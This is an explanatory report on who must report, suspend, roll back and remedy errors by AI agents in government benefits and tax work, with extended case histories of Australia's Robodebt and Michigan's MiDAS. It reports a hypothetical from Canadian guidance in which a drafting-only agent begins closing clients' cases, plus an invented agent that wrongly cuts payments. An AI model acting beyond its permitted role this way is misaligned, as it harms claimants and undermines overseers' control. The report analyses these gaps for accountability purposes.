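# Incident reporting and rollback duties for AI agents in public administration

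## AI agents in government offices and the rules that bind their users

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in other systems, such as editing a record or sending a letter, to pursue a goal with limited supervision. Public bodies, meaning government departments, agencies and local authorities, have begun to try such agents in tax, employment and benefits work. Officials make mistakes in this work too, but an agent can carry one mistake into records, payments and letters before anyone notices. Someone must then report the mistake, stop the agent, correct the records and put things right for the people affected. In the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, the rules on who must do this are spread across statutes, White House memoranda, supplier contracts and official guidance, and some of these bind governments far more firmly than others.

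### From answering questions to changing records

A chatbot produces text, which its reader may then act on. GOV.UK Chat, an assistant for the British government's main website, works this way. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the assistant is designed not to give answers outside the scope of government guidance. A wrong answer could mislead someone, but it would not change that person's file.

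A fixed-rule program that applies one formula to every case can cut a benefit or raise a debt without any machine learning, as Australia's Robodebt scheme showed. Programmers write every step of such a program in advance, so anyone with the code can work out what it will do to a given case. An AI agent instead gets a goal and a set of tools, and works out the steps itself. The Australian Government's technical guidance describes this as a cycle of perceiving, reasoning and acting, in which the agent takes in data, weighs it against its goals and constraints, carries out a step through an approved tool, and uses the result in the next round. The agent usually plans with a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, so it may take different steps on two similar files.

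This difference decides which rules apply. The main US policy on government AI is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. It is a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. The memorandum's definition of AI excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". It would therefore cover an agent that made the same error as Robodebt, but not a program like Robodebt itself.

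Agents also differ in how much they do alone. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* sets out four levels and illustrates them with meeting scheduling. At Level 1 (assistive), software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At Level 2 (semi-autonomous), the system picks a time and drafts an invitation for approval. At Level 3 (high autonomy), it schedules the meeting itself from a general instruction, logs its actions and notifies the user. At Level 4 (adaptive autonomy), it continuously monitors people's availability, reschedules within set limits and passes exceptions to a person.

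In a benefits office, a Level 1 tool would flag that a claimant's income seems to have changed. A Level 2 agent would draft the new award and the letter, and a caseworker would approve them. A Level 3 agent would change the award, send the letter and tell the caseworker. A Level 4 agent would keep adjusting awards as new income data arrived. The big step is from Level 2 to Level 3, because from Level 3 on, staff learn of an action only after it has happened.

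An agent can act outside its labelled role once it is connected to other software. In a hypothetical case in the Canadian guide, an agent meant only to draft replies starts closing clients' cases during a busy period, because the ticketing system treats certain replies as a sign that the case is resolved and nobody had blocked that link. Some clients get incomplete service as a result.

### What government agents may do alone

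The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses AI agents built on Agentforce, a Salesforce product. *IRS to Implement New AI Programs in Review Processes*, by the law firm Roetzel & Andress, reports that they help staff in the Office of Chief Counsel, the Taxpayer Advocate and the Office of Appeals to review and analyse documents and data from taxpayers. Salesforce says the agents may not make final decisions or pay out funds, according to Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025). This is a supplier's description of how it sets up its product, and is weaker than a legal limit on what the IRS may switch on later.

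Britain has planned an agent for jobseekers, powered by the AI company Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic says the system goes beyond answering questions and guides people through government processes, starting with finding work, training and support. An agent that guides people has less power than one that decides claims. But the GOV.UK team wrote in *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) that it was experimenting with ways to pass users from its chatbot to a department's own agent. With such a hand-off, an error could start in one public body and cause harm in another, making it less clear who had to report it.

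By July 2026, US state governments were using AI to process unemployment claims, court cases, prescriptions and permits, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026). In October, Google began a private preview of a government version of its Gemini AI. Its testers include the state of Missouri and the US Department of Health and Human Services. EconoTimes' *Google Starts Private Preview of AI Service for Select U.S. Agencies* (2026) reports that employees still make the consequential decisions in the preview.

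On these accounts, the IRS and Google systems are at about Level 1 or 2, and their safety depends on a person reading the agent's work before acting on it. However, an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts, as K. Sophie Will reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (2026). The Government of Canada also warns that busy employees may start to treat an agent's recommendations as decisions. If caseworkers approve a Level 2 agent's drafts without reading them, the agent is working at Level 3, even if it is documented as Level 2.

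### A hypothetical case: monthly income read as weekly

Most documented failures of public automation involved simpler software than today's agents, so an invented case helps test the rules. Suppose a public body pays an income-tested benefit and uses a Level 3 agent to process claimants' earnings.

On 3 March the agent misreads monthly income as weekly. A claimant who earns 1,300 a month is now recorded as earning 1,300 a week, more than four times the true figure. The agent changes 1,200 records in this way, cuts 900 payments and sends 900 letters about the cuts. It also calculates that 150 of those people were overpaid in the past and opens debts against them. Staff notice the error on 12 March.

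Nothing crashed, and the agent had permission for every action it took. The 300 people whose records are wrong but whose payments have not changed are easy to miss, because they have received no letter and have no reason to complain.

Canadian and Australian guidance would both have called for human review in the hypothetical case. The Government of Canada advises a review step whenever an agent's action alters a system, for example by sending, spending or updating records, unless the likely impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivial to reverse. The Australian Government lists payments, entitlements and mass notifications as sensitive actions that a human should approve beforehand. The public body in the hypothetical case either omitted this step or had staff who approved the action without properly checking it.

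### Reporting, suspension, rollback and remedy

The events of 3 March count as an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system's action or failure harms people, breaks a legal duty or corrupts records, or nearly does so. An incident can create four different duties, which people often treat as one.

Reporting means telling someone who needs to know, such as a regulator, the supplier or a more senior official. A report can trigger the other three duties, but it does not itself correct records or compensate anyone.

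Suspension means stopping an AI system from taking further actions, without yet undoing earlier ones. Switching the agent off on 12 March prevents more wrong records but leaves the first 1,200 uncorrected. Because the payment system uses those records, the next payment run will still underpay the same 900 people.

Rollback means returning records, payments and other affected systems to the state they would have been in without the faulty actions. Restoring a backup from before the errors would also erase every genuine change made since then, including new addresses, births and job losses. The public body therefore has to separate the agent's changes from everyone else's, which it can do only if it kept a log of them. Some actions, such as sending a letter, cannot be undone. For these the body needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a letter of correction.

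A remedy is what a public body owes an affected person, which may be notice, review, a corrected decision, repayment or damages. Even after a complete rollback, the body may still owe a remedy. Someone who missed the rent because of a short payment may have a late fee to cover, and correcting the database does not reimburse it. A public body can also provide a remedy without a full rollback, for example by repaying the one claimant who appeals and leaving the other 899 underpaid.

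Rules that cover one of these duties may not cover another. OMB's memorandum sets seven minimum practices for the riskier uses of AI. They include access to human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate", and a fail-safe to limit harm where practicable. None of the seven requires agencies to restore records that an AI system has wrongly changed.

### How firmly each rule binds a government

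Statute binds a government most strongly, because courts can enforce it and the government must obey it until the legislature changes it. The EU's AI Act is the only statute in the three jurisdictions written for AI in general, and it applies directly to public bodies. It places duties on the provider, who develops an AI system (or has it developed) and supplies it under its own name, and on the deployer, who uses the system under its own authority. A benefits office that builds its own agent for its own use is both provider and deployer. Annex III of the Act lists deciding who is eligible for public benefits as a high-risk use.

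Those high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were running late. For Annex III uses, the rules on classification, the technical requirements and the main duties of providers and deployers now start on 2 December 2027. A system already in service by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

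Whether these duties would apply to the hypothetical benefits agent depends on the year and on when the agent entered service. In March 2027 none of them would apply. In March 2028 they would apply in full to an agent that entered service that January, but an unchanged agent from 2026 could make the same mistake then, and again in March 2030, before its deadline arrived. This gives public bodies a reason to launch before December 2027. It also makes the definition of a significant change of design important. Developers routinely swap the language model inside an agent (GOV.UK Chat's team built it to allow upgrades to new models), and if such a swap counts, few agents will keep the later deadline for long.

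The Act's duty to report "serious incidents" to an authority is in a chapter that the amendment did not postpone. However, the duty applies to high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules that make a benefits agent high-risk.

The UK has no equivalent statute. General laws such as the Data Protection Act 2018 and the Human Rights Act 1998 apply to a public body whether or not it uses an AI agent. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the result "patchy and confused", with gaps that will leave some people unable to get redress.

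An executive memorandum is an order inside the government. OMB's M-25-21 binds federal agencies, and its strictest part covers high-impact AI, the US category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on people. By 3 April 2026 agencies had to document that they follow the minimum practices for such uses. Where they do not, they must safely discontinue the AI. That is a real duty of suspension, but an agency has several ways around it:

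- It can decide that the AI's output is not a "principal basis" for the decision, although the presence of a human reviewer does not settle the matter by itself.
- Its chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing, for instance because it would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.
- It can run the agent as a pilot "of limited scale and duration", in which case the practices apply only where practicable. An agency could plausibly describe an agent that handles a few thousand claims that way.

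The memorandum does not cover state governments, so a state unemployment office using the hypothetical agent would have no duties under it. Claimants could not sue under it either, since OMB wrote that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public". The White House can also end a memorandum whenever it wants, and M-25-21 replaced an earlier one, M-24-10, in a single sentence.

Contract terms bind the supplier to the public body, and the government can use them to pass on its own policy. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025) told agencies to write compliance with a set of "Unbiased AI Principles" into their contracts for large language models. Agencies must also give their staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. A claimant whose payment was wrongly cut is not a party to such a contract and would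 normally have to pursue the public body instead. Bargaining power also affects who bears liability. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to whoever deploys their systems, and a public body is often the deployer.

Guidance is the least binding, though it is often the most specific about agents. It includes Canada's advice on pausing an agent and recovering from its errors, and the UK's *AI Insights* page on agents. Under the UK page, no critical decision should go ahead without human expert insight, and a manager should approve each agent in writing before it goes live. The page mainly covers the small automations that staff set up for themselves in office software, which are quite different from a benefits agent with access to payments, and it allows policies and procedures to vary by team and department.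 The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which issued the page, no longer exists under that name.

| | Instrument | Legal force | Whom it binds | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Executive memorandum | Federal agencies, not states | Issued 3 April 2025; minimum practices due by 3 April 2026 |
| US | OMB memorandum M-26-04 | Executive memorandum, carried out through contracts | Federal agencies directly; suppliers by contract | Agency policies due by 11 March 2026; lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it |
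| UK | Data Protection Act 2018 | Statute | Public bodies and suppliers that handle personal data | 25 May 2018, with later amendments |
| UK | *AI Insights* | Guidance | Nobody in law | Updated 13 March 2026 |
| EU | AI Act, Annex III high-risk uses | Statute | Providers and deployers, including public bodies | 2 December 2027 |
| EU | AI Act, older high-risk systems for public authorities | Statute | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant design change |

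The US entries appear to have stayed current in the second half of 2026. On 9 July, the White House list of OMB memoranda contained no successor to M-25-21. In late August, the federal personnel office was still interpreting the high-impact category, and doing so narrowly. It told agencies that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

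In August 2026 the US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) explained in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* when AI material counts as a federal record that an agency must keep. Using an AI platform does not in itself create such a record. Whether an audit trail counts depends on circumstances, such as whether the agency relied on the material in a decision, and agencies may destroy some records once they no longer need them. The five common uses that NARA lists are all forms of research, drafting, summarising or transcription. They do not include editing a benefits file, where an agent's changes can be rolled back only if there is an audit trail.

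The UK has proposals but no new AI statute. In September 2026 the human rights committee called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. In October the government announced changes to legislation and new incident-response measures for AI security threats, as Muncaster reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026). On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop AI systems among the gaps in British law. The committee focused on the most advanced AI models and the companies that build them, so a benefits office with a faulty agent might have no new duty even if ministers accept the recommendations.

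## Robodebt: how a false debt calculation ran for years and was reversed

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used software to claim back welfare payments from people who in many cases owed nothing. The scheme became known as Robodebt, and the government has since had to undo the wrong calculation in the files of several hundred thousand people. When approving the first settlement of a class action in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Justice Murphy (2021) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

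Robodebt was fixed-rule automation, not an AI agent.

In August 2022 the government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that could compel departments to hand over documents. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in the overview of the commission's findings, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme and the benefits service, Centrelink, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy and law.

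### Income averaging, step by step

Australian law measures a benefit recipient's income by the fortnight. Someone who earns nothing for two weeks can get help for those two weeks, whatever they earned earlier in the year. Employers, however, report income to the tax office for a whole financial year, or for a period of employment within it. Robodebt combined the two kinds of record as follows:

1. The system took the income that an employer had reported to the tax office.
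2. It compared this figure with the income that the person had declared to Centrelink.
3. If the two differed, it sent a letter telling the person to confirm or correct the employer's figure online.
4. If the person did not reply, confirmed the figure or failed to explain the difference, it spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period.
5. Wherever the averaged income was high enough to reduce that fortnight's benefit, it counted an overpayment. It then issued a debt for the total, to which the department added a 10 per cent "recovery fee".

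Suppose a person earns A$26,000 over 13 fortnights of work, then spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits, earning nothing. They report all this accurately and owe nothing. But if the employer's figure covers the whole year, averaging assigns A$1,000 of income to every fortnight. At illustrative rates, recipients can earn A$150 a fortnight before their benefit falls (the free area), then lose 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar (the taper). The system would count A$850 as excess income in each benefit fortnight and calculate an overpayment of A$425. Over 13 fortnights, that makes a false debt of A$5,525, or A$6,077.50 with the fee.

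Someone else who earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year and hid it while on benefits would have the same A$26,000 on their tax record, and really would owe A$5,525. The annual figure cannot distinguish the two. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the inquiry, noted in The Conversation that averaging was especially unsuited to students because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

Averaging was inaccurate and, separately, unlawful. For a salaried employee on constant pay, the average might be exactly right, but the government still needed evidence that the pay was constant before it could claim a debt. Under the 2021 court declarations, which Murphy set out, a debt decision was invalid if officials had relied solely on averaged tax data and had no such evidence. A debt could therefore be invalid even if the person had been overpaid.

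Officials could legally charge the fee only if they had grounds to believe that the person had failed to report a change in income, and the Royal Commission found no sign that anyone had considered this.

### How the burden of proof moved to the recipient

For years before Robodebt, Human Services compared tax and benefit records but treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers picked about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if questions remained, required the employer to provide more specific pay information. Officers used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement that the result was accurate.

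Robodebt removed these checks. The department planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and the predicted savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. After the full launch in September 2016, it sent 20,000 letters a week, the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. The department no longer asked employers for details before demanding an explanation from recipients, who had to disprove the debt.

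That was often impossible, because the letters covered earnings from up to five years earlier, the department had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had closed. Officials deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Those who logged on and truthfully confirmed their annual income got no warning that the system would then average it and raise a debt. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online process.

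Many others never saw a letter. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department had reason to expect that many people would not reply, but it still treated a lack of reply as grounds for averaging. Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019) recounts that Centrelink sent eight letters to an address that Deanna Amato had left. She was no longer on benefits and had no duty to update her address. She first heard of her A$2,754 debt in January 2019, when the government took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87. After she went to court, the department recalculated the debt as A$1.48, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

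The labour savings did not last either. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries. They answered complaints about debts, whereas the old compliance officers had checked whether a debt existed.

### The warnings and what became of them

Officials had legal advice against averaging before the scheme began. The dates below come from the Royal Commission's overview and Justice Kyrou's speech *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024). The speech discusses the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), which heard challenges to benefit decisions.

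| Date | Warning | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might conflict with the law | A February 2015 briefing told ministers that legislation would be needed; the March proposal for Cabinet said that it was not |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Recipients, journalists and the Australian Council of Social Service reported false debts | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked critics in the media |
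| March 2017 | AAT member Terry Carney held averaging unlawful | Human Services did not appeal, and did not mention the decision in later cases |
| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked about legality | His April report did not question the legal authority for averaging, and ministers cited it as proof that the scheme was lawful |
| 2018 | The Ombudsman raised legality again | Human Services persuaded him to leave it out of his 2019 report |
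| August 2018 | Outside solicitors, Clayton Utz, gave draft advice that the law did not permit averaging | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers advised that averaging could not prove the debt in a court case, *Masterton* | Human Services recalculated the debt as nil, hoping to end the case, and sought the Solicitor-General's opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt | The government settled Amato's case and stopped raising debts on that basis in November |

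The Cabinet proposal left out the early legal advice that had been in the briefing. It also did not mention averaging, and it stated falsely that the way officials assessed income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) later found that one official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled Social Services while the proposal was being prepared. The Royal Commission also faulted Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, concluding that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why legislation was apparently no longer needed. Justice Beach quoted these findings at length in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

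The tribunal decisions differed from the other warnings because the tribunal could overturn debts. Kyrou reported that between 2016 and 2022 its first tier made 431 decisions that questioned the legal basis for averaging and around 114 that accepted it in the circumstances of the case. Human Services followed the tribunal's orders for each successful applicant but continued averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions, so other recipients could not cite them. An appeal would have gone to the second tier, which usually published its decisions. In May 2018 an internal recommendation advised against an appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

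The department defended itself by pointing out that not every tribunal member rejected averaging, and the 114 decisions partly support that argument. But the disagreement was a reason to seek a court ruling, and by Murphy's count the tribunal had already rejected averaging about 29 times by the end of May 2017.

The Ombudsman had no power to overturn debts, and he depended on the departments for information. Social Services first gave him a new opinion that averaging was allowed "as a last resort", and withheld the 2014 advice. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over but told him that Human Services had since changed the process to let recipients correct their income, a step the proposal had always included. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had intentionally misled him.

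An independent MP asked the Ombudsman to investigate after receiving more than 100 complaints from the public, according to Progress in Political Economy. Public servants also raised concerns that ministers dismissed or ignored, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Prime Minister's party had by then replaced those ministers in government. The Royal Commission recommended giving frontline staff a better way to provide feedback and requiring managers to respond to it.

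Amato's case ended differently because it was in court and the government could no longer defend the debt. On 27 November 2019 the government consented to a declaration that her debt was invalid. It had already returned her tax refund, and it also paid her A$92 in interest on that money.

### Finding the debts and returning the money

The government announced on 19 November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged tax data, but it kept the money it had already collected. In February 2020 it accepted in its court defence that averaging gave it no legal basis to claim a debt. It still denied having to repay the money, arguing that some people really had been overpaid even if the calculation was faulty. In May the Solicitor-General advised that it was bound to lose on this point, and on 29 May the government promised refunds. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised for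 the scheme in June (APRA, 2024). The government began paying refunds on 27 July, more than eight months after averaging stopped.

Refunds depended on how the department had calculated a debt, so recipients did not have to prove what they had earned years before. If the department had used averaging for any part of the debt, it would refund what the person had paid, along with related interest and fees, and reduce any wholly unpaid debt to zero.

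Sorting the files was still hard. The class action covered about 648,000 people, and according to Murphy both sides realised only around June 2020 that they fell into several groups:

- People with an averaged debt who had paid nothing needed only a cancellation.
- People who had paid towards an averaged debt were due a refund.
- People whose averaged debt the department had later recalculated from payslips or bank statements might be due the difference, if they had paid more than the new figure.
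- People whose debt rested entirely on records that they had supplied in reply to a Robodebt letter were due nothing.

The government sorted people into groups. For the class action settlement, the accounting firm KPMG had to verify the sorting independently, and the claimants' lawyers, Gordon Legal, could represent people who disputed their group. The government missed some people at first, and in August 2020 the court ordered it to notify those it had since identified.

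About 202,000 people received no money under the first settlement because their debts were based on their own records or because the recalculated debt was at least as large as what they had paid. Their lawyers argued that evidence obtained through an unlawful demand was tainted, but Murphy thought this argument would probably fail. The outcome was still awkward, because a person who had sent in payslips could be left with a valid debt while someone with the same earnings who had ignored the letter had theirs cancelled.

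According to the Royal Commission, the government refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The two sums overlap because people had paid the refunded money towards debts that the government then cancelled. The University of Sydney (2023) puts the scheme's reach higher, at 794,000 debts against about 526,000 people.

### Compensation and the harm that remained

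The first class action settlement, which Murphy approved in June 2021, mainly compensated people for the time they had been without their money, which the refunds had not done. The government paid A$112 million, including legal costs, and each eligible person's share depended on how much the government had taken from them and how long it had kept the money. About 394,000 people shared the fund, receiving an average of roughly A$260 each. At the time, Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful.

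The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In September 2024 two members of the class action sought to appeal against the settlement so that they could bring a claim for misfeasance in public office. That claim requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were, and that they knew of or disregarded the likely harm. The parties reached a new settlement in 2025, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026, setting aside the main 2021 orders.

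The government must now pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the original A$112 million. Of the new amount, A$475 million is for compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. The company that funded the appeal receives A$35 million of the compensation money. People from whom the government recovered money on a debt that was wholly averaged, or that exceeded the later recalculated figure, can claim A$1,750 without proving loss. Others who had an averaged debt can claim A$1,000 if they show it caused them loss. Either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. People whose debts never involved averaging remain excluded.

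About 116,000 people had registered by the time of the hearing, far fewer than the number who had debts calculated by averaging. The administrators expect to make the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028. Some people will have waited more than a decade from the original demand. Any unspent compensation money will return to the government.

Some of the harm was beyond repair. Beach referred to many documented cases of deaths connected to a Robodebt. The new settlement allows people who were close to someone who died to claim if the debt materially contributed to the death and they developed a psychiatric illness as a result. No one can now establish what every recipient owed, because many of the payslips are gone. The 2015 budget package that launched the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Dealing with the injustice cost taxpayers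 about A$2 billion, according to Santow and Sacher (2026).

### Which faults came from the fixed rules

The simplicity of the software helped with the reversal. Every averaged debt had the same defect, so a legal conclusion about one could be applied to hundreds of thousands of others, and the department could look for affected files by checking for averaging. An AI agent, by contrast, might misread one person's payslip, overlook another's change of job and handle a third case correctly. A ruling on one error would not settle the others. To find the errors, the public body would need a record of what the agent had relied on in each file, or would have to redo the files by hand.

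Robodebt's fixed rules also let lawyers identify the problem in advance, in 2014, from only a description of the formula. Lawyers reviewing an AI agent may not have a formula to assess.

But the uniformity also guaranteed that the error would recur in every file with irregular earnings and no better evidence. An agent might have noticed that a student had worked only over the summer. It could also have done some of the checking that Human Services cut, such as asking employers for fortnightly figures, if the department had given it that task.

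Most of the failure came from officials' decisions and had little to do with the type of software. They launched the scheme without legal authority, treated a failure to reply as proof of debt, sent letters to old addresses, and resisted correction because they wanted the savings. They could have done all of this with an AI agent or a large enough staff of clerks.

Averaging worked as Robodebt's designers intended. The system also had bugs that sometimes deleted income people had declared and counted some earnings twice when employers' names did not match. A rule that required officials to report only malfunctions would have covered those bugs but missed the averaging.

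### Investigations and reform since 2023

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in July 2023. They were five officials and Morrison, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. The NACC decided in June 2024 not to investigate. According to the NACC, its independent inspector found in October 2024 that its head had not sufficiently removed himself from the decision despite a declared conflict of interest. An investigation began in April 2025.

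The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) published its results on 11 March 2026 in *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026). It found serious corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson and cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer either official for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Criminal courts cannot use key admissions that witnesses made during the NACC's investigation.

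Australia has since fixed some of the weaknesses that caused the warnings to fail. As Kyrou described it in March 2024, the bill for the tribunal that has since replaced the AAT required the tribunal to publish decisions with significant legal conclusions and to tell ministers about systemic problems. It also let the tribunal compel a department to attend a hearing, and created a senior panel whose guidance other members must consider. Kyrou believed that with these powers the tribunal would have confronted Robodebt by March 2017, though he accepted that the department could have avoided a panel decision. Human Services tried something similar in *Masterton* by reducing the debt to nil before the court could rule.

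iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill* describes another bill, which required public servants to assist the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since implemented the inquiry's recommendations on budget proposals and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

Law on automated decisions has moved more slowly. The Royal Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework that would provide a clear route to review and plain-language explanations, and give independent experts access to the rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions. The government accepted 56 of the inquiry's 57 recommendations in full or in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, but it promised only to consider these two ideas. The Attorney-General's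 Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) records a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework, according to Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026).

Ministers have continued to propose new automation. In June 2026 Santow and Sacher criticised a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, for enabling automated decisions with few safeguards. On 7 September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to create a mandatory framework for automated decisions, which she describes as the country's first (*Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). *No more Robodebt* (The Medical Republic, 2026) reports that the bill would carry out both of the inquiry's recommendations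 on automated decisions. A news report republished by Kate Chaney MP (2026) said the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still consulting on its own safeguards.

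## Automated errors in Michigan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom

Public bodies in Michigan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have also wrongly accused people of fraud or cut off their payments, with software involved at some stage. None of them used an AI agent. Michigan ran a fixed-rule program that could take a case from first suspicion to wage deductions. The Dutch tax authority used a statistical score to choose whom to check, and its officials handled the rest of each case. Britain's tax authority compared two databases, and the Post Office relied on faulty accounting software. The software's share of the blame and the time it took to put things right vary considerably between these cases.

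### Michigan: fraud findings by default

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency opened the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to claimants in October 2013. The system cost $52 million, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). A ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a suit that claimants brought against contractors and officials, describes how it handled a case:

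1. MiDAS compared a claimant's file with wage records from employers and flagged any discrepancy.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 days on paper.
3. If the claimant did not reply in time, or chose certain multiple-choice answers, it recorded a finding of intentional fraud.
4. It sent notices that demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment, and allowed 30 days for an appeal.
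5. If no appeal arrived and the person did not pay, it had their tax refunds seized. If that did not cover the debt, the agency took money from their wages.

The third step caused most of the harm. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS could not assess. It recorded fraud even when people wrote on the form that they had not meant to mislead anyone. Many questionnaires concerned benefits that had ended a year or more earlier, and some went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked. The first step shared a flaw with Robodebt. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained in a later ruling that when an employer did not break a worker's quarterly pay down by week, MiDAS divided it equally over 13 weeks.

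The agency wrote these rules, and a software company, FAST Enterprises, coded them. Agency staff applied the same rules when they decided cases by hand, so having a person decide did not necessarily help. A consultancy, CSG, had advised the agency to let examiners review the system's recommendations. But under CSG's design, an examiner who disagreed with a recommendation would have needed a manager's approval, which would have made it easier to agree. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

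MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud before August 2015. Claimants were protesting the findings well before any watchdog reported on them. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). He appealed on time through the agency's website, but the agency seized his tax refund in June 2015. In September 2015 it concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it later returned the money. The state's Auditor General reported in 2016 that only 8 per cent of appealed fraud findings had been upheld and that many people had never received notice, according to Michigan Public (2016).

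The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, 22 months after launch, as a federal appeals court recounts in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. It did not roll back the old findings, and collection on them continued. Between May 2014 and July 2016 the state took almost $6,000 from the tax refunds and wages of Kristen Mendyk, a claimant in the federal suit. Mendyk accepted that she had misreported her wages but maintained that it was a mistake, then admitted the fraud in a 2017 settlement with the agency. The original findings against her had moved through several stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., and those stages appeared in the log as "batch", the label for an automatic change. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the decisions, a claim that could be tested only because the log existed.

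Under a settlement in another federal suit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, the state agreed to suspend collection and review the automated findings. In the first batch of 22,427 cases, 20,965 were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The 93 per cent error rate often quoted for MiDAS comes from this batch alone. In a further group of about 28,000 cases, the agency had overturned 47.5 per cent of those it had reviewed by May 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). By August it had reviewed more than 62,000 cases and reversed about 44,000, or 70 per cent, WKAR (2017) reported. A reversal does not prove that the payment was correct, since an honest mistake can also cause an overpayment.

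The agency refunded $20.8 million, and the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people. A new Michigan law prohibits fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer identifies.

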